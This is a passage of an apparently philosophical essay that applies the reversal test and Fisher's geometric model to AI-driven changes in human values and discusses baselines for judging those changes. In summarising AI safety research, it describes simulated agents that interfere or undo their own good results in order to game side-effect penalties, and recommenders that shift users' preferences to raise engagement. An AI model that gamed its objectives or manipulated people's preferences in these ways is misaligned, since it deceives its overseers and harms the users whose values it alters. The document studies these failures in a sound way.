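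There may also be no single pace at which values change today. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that some norms change over generations while others change suddenly. Sudden change can happen when many people have long been unhappy with a norm but kept quiet because they feared the consequences of speaking up. These people already hold the views they begin to act on, so they need less time to get used to the new norm. A similar difficulty arises in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which models how AI assistants could lock in values. It represents the strength of an AI's alignment by a single number, but acknowledges that this strength probably differs between values.

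Over very long periods, even a moderate pace of change may not satisfy someone who fears both lock-in and unrecognisable values. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that values will either stay roughly the same, which requires a frightening kind of lock-in, or drift until we would find them alien. Any pace above zero can lead to unrecognisable values if it continues for long enough, so recommending a moderate pace doesn't resolve the objection of a critic who opposes unrecognisable values as such. A moderate pace can still satisfy a critic who mainly wants people to be able to notice and correct mistakes, and who doesn't mind how far values eventually move.

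### Variety of opinion

Someone who thinks less variety of opinion would be bad and more would be good passes the test immediately. They may still be wrong about the value of variety, or wrong to expect AI to reduce it. Evidence from outside the laboratory that AI reduces variety is weak.

A critic can easily say that more variety would be good, though, so it makes sense to ask what kind they have in mind. More variety could mean more people who reject vaccination or think women should not vote. Some critics will accept this for the sake of open debate. Others will say they want more variety only on questions about which reasonable people disagree, and they can pass the test for that narrower parameter. Those who decide on reflection that they want neither more variety nor less have changed their second answer, and they need to explain why the current amount is best.

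Some critics also appear to have objected to both directions, complaining first that social media was splitting society into hostile camps and now that chatbots make everyone think alike. These complaints are less inconsistent than they sound, because a critic can want both less polarisation and more variety of opinion. A society divided into two camps, each with a single set of opinions, is highly polarised but has little variety.

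### Decisions taken by people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken voting, consumer choice and other means by which people control institutions. A critic who finds this convincing might object that people will make a smaller share of institutions' decisions.

The opposite change would be for people to make a larger share of decisions. This is easy to imagine because institutions were automating decisions long before chatbots. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) mentions cameras that ticket drivers for running red lights, machine learning systems that detect fraud and tax evasion, and algorithms for decisions about bail and parole. To apply the test, we ask whether governments should give these decisions back to people, for instance by having police officers stand at junctions again and write the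 tickets themselves.

Sparks and Jayaram favour more automation, provided that the public's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest the results, and the system considers only factors that everyone can accept as relevant. They start from the idea, developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, that people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. An officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some of this power, because the standard is vague and the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement. A machine has no will of its own, and nobody has to be polite to it to get a fair decision. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would even accept AI judges if they can write sufficiently persuasive opinions. All three think that people currently make too many decisions of certain kinds, so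 they aren't defending the present share of decisions made by people.

Critics who want to keep traffic cameras but oppose further automation are in a more difficult position. They could argue that institutions automated the easiest decisions first. Establishing that a car ran a red light takes little judgement, and the remaining decisions may be less suitable for machines. That would be a good explanation if true, but bail decisions were never easy, and a critic who would hand those back to judges no longer thinks the present share of automation is right.

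*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises another consideration, which it credits to Kulveit and colleagues. Until now, cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but this constraint will no longer apply once AI makes human labour obsolete. If so, there is a strong reason to fear a large fall in human participation. This supports only one of the critic's two answers, because it gives no reason to think that more participation than today's would be bad.

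Repeating the test at different times can also help reveal status quo bias. Suppose someone said ten years ago that institutions had automated just enough, and says the same today, after a good deal more automation. The level they consider best has moved along with the actual level. They might justify this by pointing out that machines can now make more decisions well. Without such a reason, they seem to approve of the current level simply because they are used to it, much as Smiley and Fisher's participants did.

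### The same objection with a different parameter

The critic could reply that the share of decisions is the wrong parameter. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about people's influence over institutions, which a traffic camera barely affects. A legislature still sets traffic laws, and a court can still hear a driver's appeal. If the parameter is how far people can direct and overrule their institutions, most critics would say that less would be bad and more would be good. They would then pass the reversal test without having to object to traffic cameras.

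So the same objection can fail the test when it is about the share of decisions and pass when it is about influence. Sparks and Jayaram note that automation varies in many ways, including how complicated the rules are, how closely people supervise the system and whether they can reverse its decisions. Any of these could be the parameter, and the critic's answers may depend on which one is used.

The right parameter is the one that the critic's reasons are about. We can identify it by considering cases in which one candidate changes and another stays the same. Imagine a city replaces its parking clerks with software, and residents can easily change the software's rules or overturn its decisions. People now make fewer decisions but have as much influence as before. A critic who still objects must care about something besides influence. They may think, for example, that people who face a penalty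 should be able to explain themselves to another person. Then the share of decisions made by people matters, at least for decisions of this kind, and the critic has to say whether it should be higher than it is now.

A critic can also pass the test too easily by choosing a parameter that is bad by definition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs in practice, defines "value judgment distortion" as an AI changing a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values. Hardly anyone would say that more distortion is good or less is bad, so everyone who objects to distortion passes. But passing this way doesn't show whether they have status quo bias, because they could classify any unfamiliar influence as distortion.

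The test is more informative with a neutral parameter, such as how much chatbots influence people's moral judgements. Some critics would say it would be good if chatbots had less influence than they do now. Others would want to keep some of that influence, because a chatbot can point out a contradiction in someone's reasoning. They would then have to say which influences are distortions, and the reversal test can't settle that. In general, a good parameter is one that critics and supporters could measure without first agreeing on whether more of it is better. This also rules out asking enthusiasts whether they would like more moral progress.

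### Friendship with a chatbot

For some norms, it is hard to find a suitable parameter. *Can an AI Be Your Friend?* (Arnet, 2025) reports that many teenagers interact socially with AI companions but only 9 percent explicitly consider them friends, while 83 percent of Gen Z believe that emotional ties with an AI are possible. Suppose most people come to accept that a chatbot can be a friend. The opposite change might be that people stop regarding someone they know only online as a friend, or that they stop talking to chatbots altogether. Both would depart from the present norm, but neither is clearly the reverse of accepting chatbots as friends. The EA Forum's entry on the reversal test describes it as suitable for changes "along some continuous dimension", and the meaning of friendship doesn't obviously vary along one.

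We could invent a parameter for the reversal test, but the result would depend on which one we chose. If it is the number of people who consider a chatbot their friend, critics will say that the number should be lower, and they pass the test. If it is how much someone must do for you to count as your friend, accepting chatbots as friends probably lowers that standard. Raising it would exclude many casual human friendships, which most critics would not want either, so they would have to explain why the current standard is best. Neither parameter seems to capture the objection much better than the other.

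Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* makes a similar objection. It calls AI a "moral and cosmological cataclysm" because generative AI undermines human beings' status as the distinctive bearers of language. If only human beings could use language before, it is unclear how they could have been more distinctive. On this view, the old state was already at the end of the scale, so there is no opposite change to ask about. This means we have to look for status quo bias in another way, not that the objection is stronger.

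One option is De Brigard's method of imagining that the proposed state already exists. The EA Forum also describes this method, which needs no scale. We can imagine a society in which people have considered chatbots friends for generations, and ask whether adopting our present norm would improve it. Some critics will say yes, because a chatbot can't care about anyone, however long people have believed otherwise. Their objection doesn't depend on which norm came first. Others would leave the imagined society as it is, which suggests that their objection came partly from familiarity with the present norm. But they might just be reluctant to break up friendships that people value, which would be a reason to leave either society alone.

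### Testing enthusiasts

Supporters of AI-driven change should answer the same two questions. Suppose someone welcomes AI because it will bring people's moral views closer together, which makes it easier to cooperate. They might also have welcomed it if it had made moral views more diverse, perhaps because disagreement helps people discover mistakes. If so, they are committed to the view that the present amount of agreement is worse than both a little more and a little less. Unless they can explain why, they probably welcome the change because it is new.

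Someone who doesn't know which direction of change is better may still have a good reason to try one, because society would learn from the result either way. But that only makes sense if people can undo the change if it turns out badly. An enthusiast who relies on this argument should therefore be as worried about value lock-in as any critic.

When one person answers both questions, they may notice the inconsistency and change an answer to remove it. Adapting Smiley and Fisher's first study would reveal more. Researchers could tell one group of enthusiasts that AI will make moral views more alike and another that it will make them more diverse, then ask each group whether this is good. If a large majority of each group said yes, many participants would presumably have welcomed either prediction. The same experiment with critics would show how many of them reject both.

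Enthusiasts often remind critics of earlier warnings that now seem foolish. *Status Quo Bias* (2022) mentions Plato's complaint that writing would ruin people's memories, and compares quick dismissals of AI art with the claim that photography wasn't art because the photographer only pressed a button. It adds that new technology is not above criticism. Famous mistakes like these are weak evidence about the next warning, because people who collect them tend to leave out the warnings that came true.

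Someone can strongly favor a change without having a novelty bias. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to take over most high-stakes decisions, arguing that they could become more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. The same reasons imply that it would be bad to give people a larger share of those decisions, so the test's two answers are "good" and "bad". If wise AIs were already in charge, these would also be reasons to leave them there. Whether AIs will have such qualities is a separate question, and Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only after strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims and a record of good decisions when less is at stake. Critics can doubt that anyone will be able to get this evidence, but they would need other grounds to allege novelty bias.

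## If present values are not the best possible, is a change likely to improve them?

A critic can fail the reversal test, concede that present values are probably not the best possible, and still reasonably oppose what AI is doing to them. Someone who knows nothing else about a small change to a single parameter should give it about an even chance of being an improvement. When a change affects many values at once, the chance can be much lower, even if present values are far from the best.

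People might defer too much to authority and be slightly less patient than they should be. A technology that made them a little less deferential and a lot less patient would reduce one fault but probably leave them worse off overall. The more values a change affects, the more ways there are for this to happen.

### Many values at once

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher made a similar argument about evolution in 1930, using what biologists now call Fisher's geometric model. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) describes the model, in which an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits. One point is the best combination of traits, and organisms closer to it are fitter. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction, usually changing many traits together.

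To apply the model to values, we can let one dimension be how much people defer to authority, another how much they care about privacy, and so on. Nobody knows how far any society is from the best values, so this is an illustration, and we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to make values worse.

Let *R* be the distance from the present state to the best one, *s* the length of a step, and θ the angle between the step and the direction of the best state. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the step is

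*R*² + *s*² − 2*Rs* cos θ

This is less than *R*² only if *s*² < 2*Rs* cos θ, or in other words if

cos θ > *s*/(2*R*)

The cosine is 1 for a step straight towards the best state and 0 for a step at right angles to that direction. A step at right angles always makes things worse, because it adds sideways distance without making any progress towards the best state. A longer step has to point more accurately to improve things, and a step longer than 2*R* overshoots so far that no direction helps.

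In one dimension, a step points either towards the best state or away from it, so a random step shorter than 2*R* has a one-half chance of being an improvement. In many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to the best one, so a random step of length *s* in *n* dimensions typically moves only about *s*/√*n* towards the best state or away from it. Suppose that the distance to the best state, *R*, is 100 units, *s* is 50 and *n* is 100. The step must move more than 12.5 units towards the best state to make up for its sideways movement, but it typically moves only about 5 units towards or away from it. About 0.6 percent of random steps are improvements.

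| Dimensions | Chance that a step of *R*/10 improves matters | Chance that a step of *R*/2 improves matters | Chance that a step of *R*/2 and its opposite both make matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 48% | 42% | 16% |
| 10 | 44% | 23% | 54% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.6% | 99% |

For large *n*, the chance of improvement is approximately the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *s*√*n*/(2*R*). Doubling the step length therefore lowers the chance about as much as quadrupling the number of dimensions.

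Fisher concluded that complex organisms must adapt through small mutations. Hwang and colleagues note that biologists later qualified this, because mutations with small benefits often disappear by chance before they spread, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. Something similar may be true of norms, since people may not notice a very slight improvement and so have no reason to keep it.

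### When both directions are worse

The last column of the table is a problem for the reversal test. The opposite of a step reverses every part of it. For example, if a step makes people less deferential and less patient, its opposite makes them more deferential and more patient. With 100 dimensions and a step of *R*/2, both the step and its opposite almost always make things worse, even though the present state is far from the best, so a critic who rejects both could easily be right.

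Fisher's model gives a clearer idea of when a change is too large for the test to give a definite verdict, a limit that Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Suppose the best possible state is a distance *R* from the present one, in a space of *n* dimensions. If we move from the present state in a straight line in a random direction, the best point on that line is typically only about *R*/√*n* away. When *R* is 100 units, that distance is 100 units in one dimension but only about 10 in a hundred dimensions. A step that would be small if it affected one value can therefore be large for the test if it is spread over many.

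The critic shouldn't rely on this argument too heavily. The same reasoning would have counted against printing and the growth of cities, which also changed many values at once. Anyone who thinks those changes were good overall must believe either that they were very lucky or that some assumption of the model did not hold. The model also gives little reason to oppose small changes. A random step of *R*/10 in ten dimensions has a 44 percent chance of being an improvement, so even weak evidence in its favour could raise that chance above 50 percent.

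### If the assumptions fail

*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* points out that the model assumes a single best combination of traits. If there are several peaks, a society could be near the top of a low one. Small changes would then make things worse, while a large change might reach the slopes of a higher peak. Someone who thinks present values are a mediocre local optimum therefore has some reason to prefer large changes to small ones, provided they know roughly where a higher peak is.

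Another assumption of the model is that the same change always moves an organism the same distance in the same direction. Even then, whether the move helps depends on the other changes. Suppose people defer to authority 10 units too much, and two technologies would each reduce deference by 12. Either one alone would leave people 2 units from the best level, but both together would leave them 14 units from it, which is worse than where they started. Hwang and colleagues show that such effects can create many local peaks when organisms can only combine mutations from a fixed set, even though there is a single best combination of traits. People may face a similar restriction if they can adopt new technologies only as their makers design them.

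A further assumption is that all dimensions matter equally. If a society's welfare hardly depends on ninety of its hundred values, its chance of improvement is close to that for ten dimensions. Values may also change together. Someone who becomes less deferential to teachers may also become less deferential to doctors, so counting these as two dimensions could be misleading. A long list of affected values is therefore not enough to show that *n* is large.

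In *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024) recommend treating *n* as a property of how mutations affect fitness rather than as a literal count of traits. Using a method they call crude, they estimated from the hatching rates of hybrid sunfish that *n* was about nine, though a sunfish has far more than nine traits. Nobody has a comparable estimate for human values, and the argument against large changes is much weaker if the effective number is nine than if it is a hundred.

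The chance of improvement also doesn't measure how large the gain or loss would be. Schneemann and colleagues describe versions of the model in which fitness is nearly constant on a broad plateau around the best state and then falls steeply. The formula for the chance of improvement stays the same, because it depends only on whether a step ends closer to the best state. But most steps on the plateau would barely change fitness, while a single step near its edge could be disastrous.

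Finally, the best state may move. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, more complex organisms adapt in larger steps, the opposite of what happens when the best state stays put. AI could change which norms work best even if it didn't directly influence anyone's values. For instance, trusting video recordings is a worse habit now that they are easier to fake. If the best state moves away while people's values stay the same, *R* grows and a step of a given length becomes less likely to overshoot. In the example with 100 dimensions and a step of 50 units, doubling *R* from 100 to 200 would raise the chance of improvement from 0.6 percent to about 11 percent. Someone who wants to keep present values can't assume that those values will remain as suitable as they are today.

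### Can we judge values one at a time?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects the idea that a human being is a collection of parameters, each of which either is or isn't at its best level and can be optimised separately. He thinks that Bostrom and Ord make this mistake and fail to understand people as products of a particular history. He also accuses them of offering a false choice between believing that human nature can't be improved and endorsing cognitive enhancement.

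The accusation of a false choice is overstated. Bostrom and Ord accept that someone who believes a better state exists can still have good reason not to move to it, for example because the harms of moving would outweigh the benefits. The argument from many dimensions gives another such reason, since most large changes could be harmful even if present values are far from the best.

Nordmann's point about separate optimisation is more serious, because the best level of one value may depend on the level of another. If people became much blunter but no more forgiving, they would probably quarrel more. If they became much more forgiving but no blunter, they might put up with bad behaviour that someone ought to criticise. Large reductions in either quality might be harmful too. Yet becoming both blunter and more forgiving could be an improvement, because forgiving people can take more criticism.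 Someone who considered the two qualities separately could correctly reject a large change to either one, in either direction, and still be wrong to conclude that nothing could be improved.

Fisher's model has the same limitation in its simplest form, where the best level of each trait doesn't depend on the others. Applied to values, it shows what can go wrong when many change together but leaves out how they depend on one another.

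The philosopher Steve Clarke replies that Nordmann's objection doesn't count against every use of the reversal test. Some parameters can change without much effect on anything else. For example, a city could let software issue a few more or a few fewer of its parking fines, probably without making residents less honest or patient. When a change has wider effects, we can include them, because the test concerns overall consequences. The test becomes less useful when a change has so many effects that nobody can say with confidence whether it or its opposite would be good.

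Nordmann also objects to where Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof. He argues that people who wanted action on global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real, whereas Bostrom and Ord ask people who decline to prepare for a speculative future to justify themselves. His objection is weaker when the test is applied to objections to chatbots, because people already use chatbots. A critic can also avoid the burden by saying only that supporters haven't shown a change to be good, without taking a position on the opposite change.

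### What gives AI-driven change its direction?

The low odds in the table are for steps in a random direction. If something steers the change, its direction matters far more than the number of dimensions. A step of *R*/2 is an improvement in any number of dimensions if it points within about 75 degrees of the best direction. With 100 dimensions, about two thirds of random steps are within 6 degrees of a right angle to the best direction, so a process that points 75 degrees from it does much better than chance. A process that points even slightly more than 90 degrees from the best direction makes things worse, however small its steps are.

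A change that is good at first can also become harmful if it continues. Suppose people start at a distance *R* from the best state and move at 60 degrees to the best direction. They get closer to the best state until they have moved *R*/2. Going further undoes the gain, and beyond *R* they are worse off than when they started. For example, even if AI at first benefits people by making them more open to criticism, more of the same influence might not be good for them.

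The direction of AI-driven value change could come from developers' training choices, their commercial aims, users' own deliberation or chance. There is little evidence about how much each contributes. The experiments with chatbots suggest that the direction can be consistent even if nobody chose it. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study all moved people's priorities towards achievement and power, although nobody had asked them to. A direction that nobody chose may be no more likely than a random one to improve people's values.

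A random change shared by everyone may be more dangerous than many separate ones. If a thousand communities each took their own random step of *R*/2 in 100 dimensions, about six would improve, and the others could copy those six if they recognised the improvement. If all thousand took the same random step, there would be a 99.4 percent chance that every community got worse, leaving no improved community to copy.

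In *Culture-Oriented History*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson thinks that cultural changes are most likely to be adaptive when they spread through selection, because the groups that adopted them survived, grew or attracted imitators. He thinks the outcomes of conflicts between rival movements are much closer to random, and he expects a well-adapted culture that changes mostly at random to become less adapted, for the same reason as in Fisher's model. One reader replied that selection has little effect in a world dominated by ten or twenty influential cultures. If only a few companies supply most chatbots, selection among their effects on values would presumably be weak too.

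Even strong selection would not necessarily make values better. Hanson uses "adaptive" for whatever tends to win out against its rivals, and a cruel norm can do that if it helps a group win wars. Commercial competition also favours chatbots that people pay for or keep using, and people may keep using a chatbot because it helps them think or because it flatters them. The change in values has a direction in both cases, but there is much reason to expect that direction to be good only when people use the chatbot because it helps them think.

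When a company and its users want different things, their conflict may also affect things they don't disagree about. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* examines a version of Fisher's model in which one trait has two different optima. The conflict over that trait also keeps unrelated traits, over which there is no conflict, away from their best levels. By analogy, if a company wants people to spend more time with a chatbot than is good for them, the features it adds for that purpose could also affect their patience or honesty, which the company did not want to change. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to look for side effects on values that no one is trying to influence.

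Deliberation has an advantage over the other sources of direction, because people who deliberate can accept part of a change and reject the rest. They might welcome a chatbot that points out contradictions in their moral views, but refuse to let it decide whom they should forgive. This splits a large change into smaller ones, which people can judge separately to the extent that the values involved are independent. They may still judge wrongly, and the approach only works if they notice the change while they can still refuse some of it.

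## Is the baseline the values before AI, or the values there would have been without it?

Suppose that 40 percent of people supported some norm before AI was widely used, and 50 percent support it now. Without AI, support would have grown to 55 percent. Someone who thinks the norm is good could credit AI with a gain of 10 points if their baseline (the state they compare the present with) is support before AI, or blame it for a loss of 5 points if their baseline is the support there would have been without AI.

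The starting-state baseline consists of the values and institutions that existed before AI was widely used. The no-AI baseline consists of those there would be by now if AI had not been widely used. Simple arithmetic connects them:

change since the start = change that would have happened anyway + effect of AI

In the example, the total change of 10 is the change of 15 that would have happened without AI plus AI's effect of −5. If values would have stayed the same without AI, both baselines give the same answer. If values would have changed anyway, the answers differ, and they have opposite signs whenever AI slows the existing trend without stopping it.

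To find out what AI has done, we have to compare current values with the values there would have been without it. A doctor who gives a drug to people with colds can't credit the drug with every recovery, because most of them would have recovered anyway. But the total change can still matter, because schools and courts have to adjust to all of it, whatever caused it. In the example, they have had to adjust to 10 points of change instead of 15, so a critic who mainly fears that norms change too fast should welcome AI's effect.

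The existing trend also matters for the reversal test. Before AI, a critic may say that it would be bad for support for the norm to rise above 40 percent or fall below it. But support would have risen by 15 points without AI, so someone would have had to stop that rise to keep it at 40 percent. If the critic would have accepted the rise as ordinary social change but objects when AI is involved and support reaches only 50 percent, their objection can't be to the level of support. It may be to the way AI influences people.

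### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord use a similar ambiguity in their double reversal test. They imagine that a chemical that will cause mild brain damage has entered the water supply, that nobody can remove it, and that there is no other water. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to offset the damage. It seems clear that people should take it.

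Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water, and people's brains will slowly recover. Because the therapy is permanent, they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. They could prevent this by poisoning the water themselves, but Bostrom and Ord think that would be absurd. If they are right, the higher level of intelligence is better for people than the original one, and the therapy would have been good even if nobody had ever poisoned the water.

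The general version is for someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad. We first ask whether they would take a measure to counteract an outside disturbance that is about to change the parameter, and then whether they would undo that measure once the disturbance ends. If they would take the measure but not undo it, there is a strong prima facie case that it would have been good without any disturbance.

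The argument works because "status quo" can mean either the present value of the parameter or what happens if nobody intervenes. Neither meaning explains both answers that most people give.

| What the person wants | Take the therapy? | Restore the old level later? |
|---|---|---|
| To keep intelligence at its present level | Yes | Yes |
| To avoid intervening | No | No |
| To have more intelligence rather than less | Yes | No |

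Someone who takes the therapy and refuses to poison the water is answering as if more intelligence were better.

Bostrom and Ord argue that the double reversal test already allows for transition costs, risk and other objections to the simple test. When the poison disappears, schools will have to adapt to cleverer children, just as they would if the therapy had been given without any poisoning. If people still think it would be wrong to prevent the rise in intelligence, they have presumably decided that the benefits outweigh such difficulties. People may have become used to the therapy by then, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this difference could be decisive.

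A critic might also say that using the therapy without any poisoning would set a precedent for further enhancement. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, that leaves people far more intelligent than they are today. The critic has to say when someone should have refused a therapy or kept the poison in the water.

The double reversal test doesn't always favour change. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be sensible to give them growth hormone. If the threat then went away, it might also be sensible to stop giving it, for the same reasons that count against making everyone taller.

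### An AI mediator after a propaganda campaign

We can construct a similar case for values. Suppose a country scores 60 out of 100 on a measure of religious tolerance, and a foreign propaganda campaign is about to lower the score to 50. The government offers everyone an AI mediator that helps neighbours of different religions settle their quarrels, and the score stays at 60. When the campaign ends, the score will rise to 70 if the mediator keeps running. Should the government withdraw it?

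Some people who thought that both more and less tolerance would be bad will want to keep the mediator. They have then accepted that 70 is better than 60, and will find it hard to explain why the government should not have introduced the mediator even without the campaign. But the argument is weaker here than in the water supply case.

One reason is that the government can return to the old level of tolerance just by switching the mediator off. In Bostrom and Ord's story, someone would have to poison the whole population, and restoring the old level of intelligence seems absurd partly because it requires such a drastic act. Bostrom and Ord grant that the distinction between acting and allowing may matter morally, but they are concerned only with consequences.

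The case is closer to theirs if the mediator's effect is permanent. Suppose people have learned to listen to one another, so that the score will rise to 70 even if the government switches the mediator off. To restore the old level, the government would have to make people less tolerant on purpose, perhaps with propaganda of its own. Hardly anyone would want that. This is evidence that a score of 70 is better than 60, but not that using AI to get there is acceptable.

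The argument also assumes that the mediator would have had the same effect without the campaign. If it mostly corrected the campaign's false claims, it would have had little effect without them. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by stipulating that the therapy raises intelligence whether or not there is poison in the water.

Another difficulty is that the government has already paid for the mediator by the time the campaign ends. Suppose it cost 10 million dollars to build, and its remaining benefits exceed its running costs by 6 million. It would be reasonable to keep it, but not to build it for those benefits alone. The final judgement includes the drawbacks of living with more tolerance, but not the cost of building the mediator.

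The government will also have learned a lot about the mediator. A cautious person might have opposed it before the campaign because nobody knew whether it would favour one religion, accepted it in an emergency, and wanted to keep it once it had proved impartial. These judgements are consistent, so this person shows no sign of status quo bias. The same reply is less convincing in the gene therapy case. Bostrom and Ord assume that the therapy is medically safe, so the main uncertainty is what a more intelligent society would be like. The years of poisoning reveal little about this, because intelligence stays at its old level throughout.

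Finally, the people who decide whether to keep the mediator have been talking to it for years, and it may have changed the values they use to judge it.

Repeating the story can still help show what level of tolerance a critic thinks is best. Suppose there are several campaigns, and after each one a lasting effect of the mediator raises tolerance by 10 points. Eventually, people might tolerate forced marriages or the abuse of children for the sake of religious peace. A critic who would undo the rise from 80 to 90 but not the one from 70 to 80 probably thinks the best level is around 80, even though they began by objecting to any change from 60.

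### Baselines for side effects

AI safety researchers have faced the same choice of baseline in trying to build systems that complete a task without needless damage. A robot that has to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything that the robot should leave alone, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it a general penalty for changing its surroundings. At each step, it receives

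*r* − *βd*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state, and *β* determines how much deviations matter. If *β* is suitable, the robot will go around the vase, but it will still break eggs when someone has asked for an omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines with software agents in small simulated worlds. The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. But nobody can restore the dish once the person has eaten it, so the starting-state baseline counts the meal as damage. With two of the three measures of deviation they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, which they call interference. An agent with no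 penalty for deviating left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty made the agent's behaviour worse.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere. But it causes a different error, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another world, the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed.

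With the stepwise inaction baseline, the researchers compare the current state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent is penalized once for removing the vase from the belt and has nothing to gain by putting it back. This baseline avoided both errors in the experiments, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact one step later and breaks only afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts, one that includes the last action and one that doesn't, and assume in both that the agent does nothing afterwards.

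It can also be hard to say what doing nothing means. If an agent is driving along a winding road and does nothing, the car will crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee makes no difference, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

Similar errors could occur if developers trained a chatbot to avoid changing people's values.

| Baseline | Values with which we compare people's current ones | Possible error |
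|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Those they held before AI | The chatbot resists changes that people make by themselves |
| Inaction | Those they would hold if nobody had used AI | The chatbot undoes improvements that people asked for |
| Stepwise inaction | Those they would hold if AI had done nothing in the latest step | Developers overlook slow effects, or excuse harmful ones because stopping would be worse |

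In the example at the start, people would have raised support for the norm from 40 to 55 percent by persuading one another. A chatbot penalized for any departure from 40 percent would have a reason to discourage them. Under the inaction baseline, a chatbot that had helped two families end a feud would have a reason to restart it. And once hospitals and schools depend on AI, it would be a disaster if AI suddenly did nothing, and almost any effect on people's values would look harmless by comparison.

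The stepwise baseline makes it easy to underestimate gradual change, so anyone who uses it has to add up the steps. A chatbot that moves a value by half a point a year has a small effect at each step but moves it 10 points in 20 years.

The double reversal test also uses the stepwise baseline. When the propaganda campaign ends, doing nothing leads to a tolerance of 70 only if we take the mediator's lasting effect for granted. Tolerance was 60 before the mediator, and it would still be 60 if there had never been one. The test can therefore help us decide what to do next, but it doesn't measure how far AI has already changed people's values.

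### Baselines for changing preferences

People's preferences would change without AI too, which makes it harder to tell when a system has influenced them. Recommender systems, for example, choose what people see on sites such as YouTube, and one that maximises long-term engagement can do better by shifting people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) aims to detect such shifts before deployment.

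The researchers use two baselines. One is people's initial preferences, which the researchers call "very crude" because people often change their preferences for good reasons. The other is what they call natural preference shifts, which are ideally the changes people would go through if they had access to all content and could take it in. Nobody can observe those changes, so the researchers use a recommender that picks items at random as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

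They tested this on simulated users. The table shows how much the users would value the items they chose, judged by their final preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| What the recommender was trained for | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
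| Equal weight on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender that maximised engagement served users well by their current preferences, but the items it recommended had negative value by the preferences users would have had without it. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain from changing people's preferences, the results don't show how often this happens on real sites. They accept that their method may penalise harmless changes, because staying close to a trusted baseline is only a cautious substitute for knowing which changes are good.

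Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, generalise the problem to AI assistants. They use a reward function that can change over time to represent everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. The function's natural evolution is how it would change if the AI always did nothing, and the AI influences the person if it causes the function to evolve differently. An AI can therefore influence someone by preserving preferences that would otherwise have changed.

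They use simple imaginary cases to show that each baseline can go wrong. Suppose Bob believes in conspiracy theories and wants to see more of them. A system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system will try to make him believe again, because it still serves those initial preferences.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Without an assistant, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. An assistant that serves the ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The no-AI baseline doesn't prevent this, because an assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it will also encourage him to become a poet.

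A stricter rule would forbid the assistant to make a user's values any different from what they would have been without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the assistant can obey this rule only by doing nothing. The rule would also forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since they often use these to change themselves.

Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider using the no-AI state as a minimum. An assistant may influence people only if the expected result is at least as good as it would be without the assistant, according to every set of preferences those people could come to have. This rule allows improvements, but in Bob's case it again permits only inaction, because he would disagree with his other self about whether to see conspiracy theories. Someone who wants to allow more than this has to decide which preferences count.

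They suggest that the same model could describe a society, with one reward function representing its members' combined preferences. The errors would then be more serious, because a chatbot that kept a whole society's values at their starting point would cause value lock-in.

### Would values have changed as much without AI?

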